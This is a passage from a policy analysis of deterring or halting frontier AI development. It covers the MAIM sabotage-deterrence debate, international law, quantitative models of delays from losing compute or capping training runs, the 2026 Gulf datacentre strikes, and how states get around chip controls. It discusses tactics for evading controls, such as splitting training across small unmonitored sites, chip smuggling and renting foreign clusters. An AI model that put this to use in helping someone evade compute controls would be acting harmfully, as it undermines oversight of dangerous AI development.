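Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They never specified how destructive, yet rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. Laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that a threshold such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) would be too vague to use. Governments could make the limits clearer by talking, and if that failed, a minor act of sabotage would serve as a warning.

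The best example offered, a national blackout, is less reassuring than it looks because automated AI research is harder to recognise. Nobody knows exactly how bad a blackout must be to start a war, but everyone can tell when one has happened, whereas two governments could look at the same AI lab and disagree in good faith about whether its research was automated.

### Would a state carry out the threat?

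Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation. A country that launches a first strike can expect a devastating one in return. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the gain *V* at which a first strike would just break even:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*.

Here *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is a loss the attacker suffers either way. With *π* at 10%, *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, the attacker would have to gain 910 from a successful strike to break even. Doubling *D* raises that to 1,810. Larger or better-protected arsenals therefore make a first strike less attractive.

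In the same model, the winner of the race to AGI dominates the loser so completely that the loser cannot strike back. If the winner's AI escapes control, both countries face ruin. The assumption of complete domination is debatable, but leaders who share it will want to stop a rival before it builds AGI.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. They say it relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, so a state needn't survive an attack or prove who carried one out. Fear of sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim would never learn who was responsible. This is a fair answer to critics who test MAIM against every condition of nuclear deterrence, but a state that sabotages a rival still has to worry about how the rival will respond.

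Wildeford and Delaney think fear of retaliation could undermine the threat of sabotage. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project would risk that response, and a missile strike on a datacentre would presumably be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. The United States could make that choice more likely by threatening massive retaliation, protecting its projects and hiding their progress.

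Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American nuclear threat as evidence that vague warnings work. If it does work, it should also discourage foreign governments from sabotaging American AI projects, which weakens China's side of the mutual threat in MAIM. They would probably answer that small covert operations, at the bottom of the escalation ladder, are less likely to start a war. They point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology as part of their job. Low-level sabotage is therefore quite believable, but it is also the kind least likely to stop a determined state.

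Wildeford and Delaney observed in 2025 that governments saw AI training as legitimate and missile attacks on datacentres as "beyond the pale". Attacks on datacentres in the Gulf in 2026 have made such strikes less unthinkable, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more tolerant of sabotage as they grasp what superintelligence could do. They may be right, but until attitudes change, a rival could easily take a threat of sabotage for a bluff.

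### Would the damage outweigh the prize?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a state that gives in to a threat of sabotage is certain to lose its project, while a state that carries on loses it only if the sabotage succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection in their reply.

Military theorists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will suffer even if the plan succeeds. Threatening to sabotage an AI project is mainly deterrence by denial. Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, since developers can go back to a checkpoint and an attack is unlikely to reach all of their hardware. A state that hopes to dominate the world, or fears that its rival will, might well go ahead despite the risk of delay.

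Suppose a government values success at *G* and expects to succeed with probability *p* despite the sabotage. If carrying on costs it *C*, including the harm it expects from escalation, it will give up only when

*pG* < *C*.

With *G* at 1,000 and *C* at 50, the threat has to reduce the chance of success below 5%. An attack that only delayed the project could leave that chance far higher. The other option is to raise *C* by threatening targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis warns that this would turn a fairly stable kind of deterrence into a much more dangerous one.

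He may be too pessimistic, for two reasons. First, as he notes himself, governments often avoid risks, and might not spend heavily on a project they expected to lose, even if the average payoff favoured it. Second, dominance depends on finishing first. A project that is six months ahead loses its lead if it is set back nine months, so a delay could remove most of the payoff. However, the rival would then be in front and would have to expect sabotage in turn.

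Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would help even against a state that refused to stop. If rivals reserved their harshest threats for full automation, that state would have a reason to choose less dangerous methods. It would also have to divert money from research to protection, and if it ignored several warnings, it would reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but most of them would only make the race slower or safer. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state facing such a response would continue whatever the consequences, but no past experience can show whether they are right.

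### The risk of war between nuclear powers

States have started wars to stop a rival from becoming much stronger. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack may not be able to eliminate a rival's programme. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it's hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks harmless. On this last point they draw on Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of what makes preventive war more or less likely.

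Clearer evidence of danger would weaken those doubts and make a threat of sabotage more believable, but it would also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and think a state might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Taiwan's importance to the chip supply adds to this risk, because the island's status is already a possible cause of war.

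Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, support deterrence as an alternative to a race, partly because mutual threats slow both sides down. But they warn that better security could make projects very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack. If that happened, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

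### What international law allows

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, list the exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024). A state may use force with the other state's consent, with the Security Council's authority, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. China and the United States can each veto any Security Council resolution that would authorise force against them.

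The remaining legal justification is self-defence, but Corn and Jensen, who consider American operations against China, conclude that developing AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack. A missile strike on a datacentre would therefore almost certainly be illegal under current law. Explicitly threatening one could also be illegal, which is a problem for a policy that depends on clear threats. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance could itself be considered an act of war, and that sabotage could be considered a proportionate defence. They are describing what states should come to accept, which would require a big change in how states understand self-defence.

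The law on covert cyber operations is more permissive. Corn and Jensen think most would not count as a use of force. Such operations could still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other has the right to decide for itself. Whether one does depends on its purpose and effects, and there is little state practice to go by. Corn and Jensen conclude that a carefully limited operation to slow China's AI research might not break any rule, though they don't recommend one.

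Under their test, an operation meant only to slow a project might escape the ban on coercion, but the same operation comes much closer to coercion if it is meant to make a rival change its AI policy. This is a difficulty for MAIM because the purpose of deterrence is to change the rival's policy.

### Official positions and alternatives to mutual threats

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects. Both issued formal statements on AI in late July 2025, and the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, says they reached opposite conclusions. NIPP objects to treating AI like a weapon that inspectors can count and limit. It also argues that China would benefit from slowing everyone else down because it is behind in important areas. Many American officials who share that suspicion would presumably resist the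 inspections that MAIM needs.

American leaders have talked more about winning. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. MAIM's designers expect rivals to sabotage that sort of project. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, and they fear that American policy could provoke it to start.

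Work on a US deterrence policy is moving toward deterring the sabotage that MAIM relies on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear strategic posture a significant gap and proposes a mostly classified plan for officials, along with a short, deliberately less specific public statement. Under such a policy, the US would respond to the theft of American models or attacks on American AI infrastructure with sanctions and diplomatic penalties.

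Other proposals from 2026 would give rivals less reason to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could reassure other countries that it won't use powerful AI to dominate them. Its options include diplomacy, respect for sovereignty written into the specifications that guide a model's behaviour, and rules about who in government may use the most powerful systems. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States more resilient, so that a rival's breakthrough would be less threatening and American progress could continue. Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, combines resilience with restraint by both countries (*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). These measures would make war less likely if they worked, but resilience alone would do little to delay a dangerous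 model.

Barnett and Scher judge that a world of mutual sabotage threats would probably be safer than an open international race. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium in such a world, mainly because development would be slower, and as high in a race led by a US national project. But they rate the risk of war as high in both. They also think the threats would leave a basic problem unsolved, because the United States and China might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons, and lose control of it, even if each convinced the other that it did not seek dominance. Barnett and Scher would use the threats as a step towards an agreed halt, with more monitoring and less AI infrastructure on both sides.

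Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacentres. As with other chip controls, violations would be easier to see and there would be more time to respond. But a state would have to threaten force over a factory or datacentre years before anyone could show that the AI it made possible was dangerous.

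## How much time does a loss or a limit of computing power buy?

A developer that loses chips but keeps receiving new ones will probably fall behind by months. Delaying it by years also requires restricting future deliveries. A limit on the size of training runs works until better methods make a dangerous model possible within the limit. If the dangerous model needs a hundred times more computing power than the limit allows, most published estimates of how fast methods improve imply that the limit would last between one and six years.

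### An illustration: losing 90% of the chips

Suppose a country's AI computing power triples every year, close to the worldwide growth rate mentioned earlier, and the country then loses 90% of it to an attack, a seizure or an order to switch the chips off.

If the country has to rebuild from the surviving 10%, and that remainder triples every year as the whole did before, the old total returns when 0.1 × 3<sup>*t*</sup> = 1. The time needed is

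*t* = ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

From then on, the country stays 2.1 years behind its original schedule.

The result is very different if new chips keep arriving as planned. If the original total was 1, the country was due to receive another 2 over the next year, bringing it to 3, and it still receives them. Having lost 0.9, it has 3<sup>*t*</sup> − 0.9 after *t* years. It regains the original total in 7 months, reaches 3 about 3 months late, and reaches 9, the level due after two years, only one month late.

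The delay shrinks because deliveries get bigger every year while the loss stays the same size. Most of the chips the country owns a year after the loss will have been made since then. Rebuilding from the surviving chips takes so much longer because it amounts to losing 90% of all future deliveries as well as 90% of the existing chips.

| Deliveries after losing 90% of the chips | Time to regain the old total | Delay in reaching the level due after one year |
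|---|---|---|
| As planned | 7 months | 3 months |
| Half of what was planned | 11 months | 9 months |
| A tenth of what was planned | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |

A company that loses one datacentre is near the top of the table, because its suppliers can keep delivering chips. A whole country that loses its datacentres might be lower down, because companies presumably pay for new chips partly with what the old ones earn. Under a moratorium on making chips there are no deliveries, so computing power can't return to its old total until the moratorium ends.

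Losing chips should delay capability by less time than it sets back the chip supply, because methods improve in the meantime. If better methods also tripled each chip's effective output every year, effective compute would grow ninefold a year, and the loss in the bottom row would delay capability by ln 10 ÷ ln 9, or just over one year. This assumes researchers would improve methods as quickly with a tenth of the chips, which is doubtful.

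### A fixed limit on training runs

Now suppose a law or treaty limits the compute in any one training run but leaves people free to improve their methods. Let the dangerous model need *R* times the effective compute that the limit allows today, and let better methods multiply the effect of each operation by *a* every year. A permitted run can produce the dangerous model after

*t* = ln *R* ÷ ln *a* years.

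If *R* is 100, the limit lasts 4.2 years when *a* is 3, 2.6 years when *a* is 6 and 1.7 years when *a* is 16.

The net delay is shorter than that, because developers would have needed some time to build the dangerous model even without a limit. Suppose the limit freezes training runs at their present size, which would otherwise have tripled every year.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Arrival with the limit | Arrival without it | Net delay |
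|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | 6 months |

When methods improve quickly, the limit expires sooner, and the larger runs it prevented would have mattered less anyway.

Setting the limit ten times lower would add 2.1 years to the net delay at the slowest of these rates, 1.3 years at the middle one and 10 months at the fastest. This is a good argument for a strict limit, although it would also forbid more harmless work.

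The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations and ban those above 10<sup>24</sup>, a threshold a hundred times higher. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a run small enough to escape monitoring could match today's 10<sup>24</sup>-operation models in 4.2 years.

Scher and colleagues would let the coalition change the thresholds after the treaty took effect. To keep pace with threefold yearly progress, the coalition would have to cut them by two-thirds every year. After about four years, the ban threshold would have fallen a hundredfold, to the level below which research is unmonitored now. If the treaty's restrictions on research cut the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, that fall would take 11 years instead of four.

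### Estimates of how fast methods improve

Published estimates of the yearly gain differ by a factor of about four, and the uncertainty around some of them is much larger.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| MIT group, 2025 | 2.1 times | 6.2 years |
| Earlier study, 2024 | 2.8 times | 4.4 years |
| Time-horizon study, 2025 | 3.5 times | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, 2025, most capable models | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 2.6 years (1.2 years to never) |
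| Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, 2025, most efficient models | 9 times (range 3 to 40) | 2.1 years (1.2 to 4.2 years) |

The two highest figures come from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests to place all the models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

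*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is how strongly capability responds to compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes that had the same training recipe gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

The average for *k* rests on three families of models, all from Meta. The estimated gains are 4 and 5 times a year for two of them and 20 for the third, Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the outlier and trust it less, so 4 or 5 may be a better figure than 6. But a developer working within a limit would choose the most efficient methods available, which Ho and colleagues estimate improved faster, by about 9 times a year.

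They also estimate that with compute held fixed, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale (range 0.1 to 0.5). The frontier has risen by 0.55 points a year. If the central estimate is right, a freeze on compute would slow progress by somewhat less than half, as long as research on methods continued as before.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, the MIT group in the table, give reasons in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) to think that algorithmic progress wouldn't carry on as before. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved little, and their combined saving was less than tenfold. The exception was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older type called the LSTM. The transformer's measured advantage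 grew from about 8 times to 29 times as models improved. They extrapolate that at the compute budgets of 2023, even an early transformer was about 350 times as efficient as an LSTM.

Some designs give a bigger advantage at larger scale. Developers who used the same design on more and more chips got more out of it each year without inventing anything, which can look like a steady stream of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes of this kind, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. A limit on compute would stop developers from getting more out of existing ideas in this way. It could also make new ideas harder to find, since an innovation that matters at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test.

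These results probably make the higher estimates less likely to hold under a strict limit. But the MIT group's models had at most 29 million weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, so the extrapolation covers an enormous range. Their study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. It cites a separate estimate that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Two more advances of that size would close a hundredfold gap, and nobody can predict when the next one will come. A limit that looks safe for six years at the average rate of progress could therefore fail much sooner.

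An authority could watch for such a jump. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two to three months. It also gave a false alarm in 38% of tests where the pace hadn't changed, so the authority would need other evidence before tightening a limit.

### What happens when experiments are short of chips

Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model around this. If *A* is the quality of methods and *E* is the compute spent on experiments, then *A* grows at a yearly rate proportional to

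*E*<sup>*λ*</sup> ÷ *A*<sup>*β*</sup>.

More experiments speed up progress, but progress also slows because developers find the easiest ideas first, which the term *A*<sup>*β*</sup> represents. Developers therefore have to keep adding compute to keep methods improving at a constant rate.

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it can complete half the time. The model's main result is that if growth in compute halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then manage month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

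The projected dates are probably outdated. They assume that time horizons keep doubling every seven months, but Ho and colleagues found that the pace of frontier progress roughly doubled around April 2024. The estimated delays are more useful. They are longer for harder milestones, because developers reach the easier ones before the slowdown has had much effect. For the same reason, a restriction imposed shortly before a dangerous capability arrives would delay it less.

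The same equation shows what might happen if compute for experiments stopped growing altogether. Suppose methods are improving threefold a year when the freeze begins. The time needed for a further hundredfold improvement is then

*t* = (100<sup>*β*</sup> − 1) ÷ (*β* ln 3).

That is 7.9 years with *β* at 0.25 and 16 years with *β* at 0.5, compared with 4.2 years if methods kept improving threefold. Both values of *β* are invented, and the answer depends heavily on which is closer to the truth.

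A limit on individual runs wouldn't cause this slowdown by itself. A company that can't use 100,000 chips for one large run can use them for thousands of small experiments, which might even speed up its research on methods. To slow that research, a government would have to limit the total number of chips or restrict what companies do with them.

It is still unclear how much shortages slow research. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of their model against two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizon rose with training compute in much the same way in both. They don't regard this as decisive, and it doesn't test whether methods improve more slowly when developers can run fewer experiments. DeepSeek's success with comparatively little infrastructure suggests that a shortage needn't stop progress, but DeepSeek could also learn from companies that had more chips,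 which wouldn't be possible if every developer were short of them.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute is the only bottleneck. That rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without extra chips. They say their forecasts apply only until such a process begins, if it ever does. But the people who most want to stop a training run usually worry about this possibility, and if it happened, the delay could be much shorter than the model implies.

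### A simulation of attacks on computing power

One analyst has simulated how far attacks on computing power would set back American or Chinese progress towards superintelligence. The simulation has not been peer reviewed, but it combines the loss of chips, later deliveries and improvements in methods, which the simple examples above treat separately.

The analysis assumes that AI reaches a given level, either superhuman AI research or superintelligence, at a certain amount of effective compute. A forecast of chip production gives the world's future compute, and data on known clusters help divide it between countries. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% because the analyst assumes it will lose some access to foreign chips. The analyst then uses a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how quickly compute leads to better methods. Finally, the analyst removes some of a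 country's compute, runs the forecast again and measures how much later the country reaches each level.

The analyst tried three scales of attack:

- In the mildest, a country loses either 50–90% of its existing compute or much of its future chip supply.
- In the middle one, it loses both at once.
- In the most severe, it also keeps losing 90% of its new compute every month.

Losing existing compute caused little delay, even when 90% was lost, because new chips soon replaced it. The maximum delay from losing future chip supply instead was nearly ten times as long. The illustration at the start of this section gives a similar ratio (2.1 years to 3 months). But losing supply mattered much less once most of the chips needed for superintelligence were installed, which is roughly when evidence of danger would be strongest.

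Losing both at once didn't increase the maximum delay much, but it meant an attack could come later and still be effective. Continuing losses had the largest effect, because compute becomes more valuable to research as it gets scarcer. Even so, an attack in the last year before superintelligence didn't delay it by more than three years in any scenario. Overall, the analyst estimates a delay of roughly one to five years, with no permanent halt unless the country gives up.

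The results depend on the AI Futures Project's model, in which AI systems take over more and more of the research and improve methods very quickly near the end. Lost chips then matter less, because each remaining chip achieves far more. If compute is the main constraint, as Whitfill and colleagues suggest, the delays would be longer.

The simulation also assumes that the country keeps racing and spends as much on new datacentres as planned. The analyst accepts that private investors and insurers might withdraw after an attack, which could lengthen the delay considerably if the government didn't replace their money. One to five years is a plausible range, but for these reasons it shouldn't carry much weight until other researchers have tested it with different assumptions. The range also covers only how much later superintelligence would arrive, and time gained by force may be hard to use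 for making AI safer.

### Handing the surviving chips to one project

A government can offset much of a loss of computing power by taking chips from other companies and giving them to its leading project. In the simulation, the leading project receives 90% of the surviving compute. It also stops serving customers, which had taken up 37% of its own compute, and uses all its compute for AI research and development.

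Suppose the leading company owned 20% of the country's compute before an attack (the 20% is invented for illustration). After serving customers, it had 63% of that left for research, or 12.6% of the national total. The attack destroys 90% of all compute, and the government gives the company 90% of what remains, which is 9% of the old total. The company's project has then lost less than a third of its research compute, even though the country has lost 90% of its chips. If half the chips had survived, the same 90% share would give the project more than three times the research compute it had before.

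When the simulated government did this in the same month as a mid-level attack, the attack caused almost no delay. After some of the milder attacks, the leading project could end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack. An attacker that expected to delay the leading project by years could therefore speed it up instead.

This is close to the best case for the defending country. The government can take the chips only once, and it would need the legal power to do so. In practice, taking them would probably require more than a month. The surviving chips could be of different types and in many places, which would make them awkward to use for a single large training run, though still useful for experiments. Hospitals, banks and other customers would lose services they depend on, which could provoke strong political opposition.

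Pooling chips could also weaken a peaceful moratorium on chip production. If the country in the example lost no chips, giving the leading company 90% of all compute would multiply its research compute by seven. With compute tripling every year, that increase would otherwise take nearly two years of new chips. A moratorium would therefore need some limit on how many existing chips one project can use, such as the draft treaty's monitoring of large clusters.

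### How long a damaged datacentre stays out of use

The Harris brothers of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, estimated that sabotage could put a leading American datacentre out of action for months, and that one type of attack could do so for six months to a year. The estimates come from a report covered in Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Many replacement parts had waiting lists of several years, so an outage of that length is believable. But outsiders can't check the longer estimate, because Gladstone redacted the details behind it.

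In an actual case from early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Early in its response, AWS estimated that it would need "at least a day" to restore full power, according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*. It also warned customers to expect a "prolonged" recovery, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on 3 March.

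By the end of April, AWS expected several more months of disruption. Full recovery could take nearly half a year, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). In September, more than six months after the attacks, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that there was still no recovery date. AWS was replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

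These were ordinary cloud datacentres in a war zone, so they are an imperfect guide. Bahrain suffered further disruption in April, and AWS had little reason to rebuild quickly while more attacks were likely. A company in a country at peace could probably repair comparable damage faster, unless it had to wait for scarce parts. Still, Gladstone's estimate of up to a year no longer looks extreme.

Some of the losses are permanent. AWS can't recover data that customers kept only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported that most customers had moved their work elsewhere in time, after AWS began recommending it in March. A developer that kept its only checkpoint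 in a destroyed datacentre would have to start the run over, which is a good reason to store copies elsewhere, as the K2 Team did.

Even a long outage at one site can delay the company that owns it only briefly. If a company permanently loses a tenth of its compute, while its deliveries continue and its planned total triples every year, it is less than three weeks behind schedule six months later. If it loses half, it is nearly three months behind.

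## Would the work move elsewhere or pass to a rival?

If a halt covers only one site, company or country, the work can continue elsewhere. A frontier training run is harder to move than ordinary computing because it needs so many linked chips. But Chinese companies already train on American chips outside China, and a rival can start from someone else's weights or methods. If the United States halted alone, China would probably catch up in roughly 7 to 14 months, and it might well take the full 14 because Chinese developers rely on American models to improve their own.

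### Where the work went after the Gulf attacks

After the drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf datacentres, most customers moved their work much faster than AWS could repair the buildings. AWS divides each region into availability zones of one or more datacentres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The March strikes damaged one zone in Bahrain. Help Net Security reported that a second zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

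Most customers had left Amazon's cloud service in Bahrain before it failed in April, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), so they needed less than two months to move. The others had to use backups or find substitutes for data they could no longer reach. The service was still down in mid-September. The Emirates normally restrict moving data abroad but let some organisations do it, as Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported. Even so, the early disruption took down banking apps and corporate services across the region.

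A frontier developer would find such a move harder. A bank's website can run on ordinary servers in almost any region, but AI chips are scarce. Amazon expects to be short of computing power this year and next, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A developer that lost its main cluster would probably have to take chips from its customers or its other research. Training is easier to move in one respect, because no users depend on a model that is still being trained.

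The Gulf case can't show how long that would take, because the damaged sites were cloud datacentres. Iran also threatened a $30 billion Stargate AI datacentre in the Emirates but never struck it, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The case does show that neighbouring backup sites can fail together. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand, so a developer would need to keep its backup checkpoints in a different region.

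Attacks may also change where companies build. OpenAI had planned to lease 1 gigawatt of a 5-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, but hadn't signed by September. A gigawatt of computing power costs at least $50 billion, according to the Hindustan Times article. OpenAI hasn't said whether the war is the reason it hasn't signed. If it is, and OpenAI builds the same capacity in a safer country, the attacks will have moved future training more than they delayed it.

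### Training on chips in other countries

CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, says China could close the gap in computing power by smuggling chips, using foreign hardware remotely or making its own chips. 80,000 Hours reports that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, and that Chinese companies get many of them legally. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits.

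The known smuggling cases are small compared with a frontier cluster. One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. That would buy about 5,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, or 5% of the 100,000 chips that Fithian thinks OpenAI needed for Astra. Investigators presumably find only part of the trade, so the total could be much larger.

Renting is the biggest channel. Chips in a foreign datacentre never enter China, and US export rules long let Chinese companies use them there. Tencent has a deal to rent from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented computing power is in Malaysia and Singapore.

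In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly home with the finished model. At eight chips per server, which is common, they had about 2,400 chips. If each chip did 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the cluster would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about ten days. The cluster would still be about a fortieth of the size Fithian estimates for Astra.

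Governments can narrow these routes. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Owners of servers in Malaysia could still rent them to Chinese companies, but the US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting too. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) relayed reports that datacentres in the region had unused capacity and that the Chinese developer Zhipu had postponed releases because it lacked chips.

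An order to halt training under the FRONTIER Act would bind the company itself, so an American developer couldn't lawfully escape it by renting chips in Malaysia. A Chinese developer could keep training there unless the United States also controlled who used its exported chips.

### Training over many small sites

Controls on large datacentres would achieve less if a developer could spread one run over many small ones. Connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a datacentre, so some of the computing power would go to waste. Let *C* be the number of chips a run would need in one place, *c* the number at each small site, and *e* the share of their output that remains useful. The number of sites needed is

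*N* = *C* ÷ (*c* × *e*).

Under the draft treaty, an unmonitored site could have at most 16 H100s. Matching a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take 6,250 sites if no efficiency were lost, or 12,500 if slow connections wasted half the output. The larger network would contain 200,000 chips, worth about $6 billion, and many people would know about parts of it. Investigators would very probably find some of the sites.

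The treaty's threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is much easier to reach. One 16-chip site would need four years, but 32 such sites, with 512 chips in total, would need three months even at half efficiency. A strict limit on training runs is therefore hard to enforce against small networks, though such networks would remain far from the frontier.

Electricity use roughly indicates how large a site must be before detection becomes likely. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories estimate that a cluster equivalent to 471,000 high-end processors draws 751 megawatts. That is about 1.6 kilowatts per processor, so 100,000 processors in one place would draw about 160 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Sixteen processors draw about as much as 20 American homes. To find sites that small, inspectors would have to rely on sales records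 and whistleblowers.

Reinforcement learning could make the problem worse, because separate sites can generate the model's attempts with less communication between them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share would fall from 67% to 7%. With this shift, inspectors can rely less on developers needing one enormous, tightly connected cluster.

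### Weights, open models and researchers

A rival that steals a model doesn't need to repeat its training. Stolen weights are easy to use but hard to take unnoticed, because the files are often terabytes in size, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* by the AI policy think tank IAPS. An idea for a better algorithm is easier to take, because a researcher can memorise it. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining is worth less to a thief than a finished model, because it still needs reinforcement learning, which now uses much of the compute.

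The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government. If they race ahead anyway, China could have their best models almost as soon as they do. The United States might even end up with a larger lead by slowing development and using the time to improve security.

Anyone can download open-weight models, so nobody has to steal them, and no halt can recall them. In September the nonprofit Mozilla estimated that the best of them were about 4.4 months behind the best closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But the largest need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points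 lower than the leading open model, and the best that fits on one GPU scores 23 points lower. A small group training in secret would therefore start further behind the best closed models than 4.4 months.

Researchers can also take their knowledge abroad, but so far few appear to be leaving the United States for China. Qian reports that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as leading American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. She concludes that a brain drain wouldn't matter much during a pause. That is probably right for a pause of a few months, but her figures come from years when American companies were expanding, and a long ban on frontier research would remove one of the main reasons to stay.

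Methods can spread even if nobody relocates. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives both examples and suggests that seeing a breakthrough may encourage others to try harder to copy it. A halt imposed after a breakthrough is public can't stop others from knowing about it.

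### Would China take the lead?

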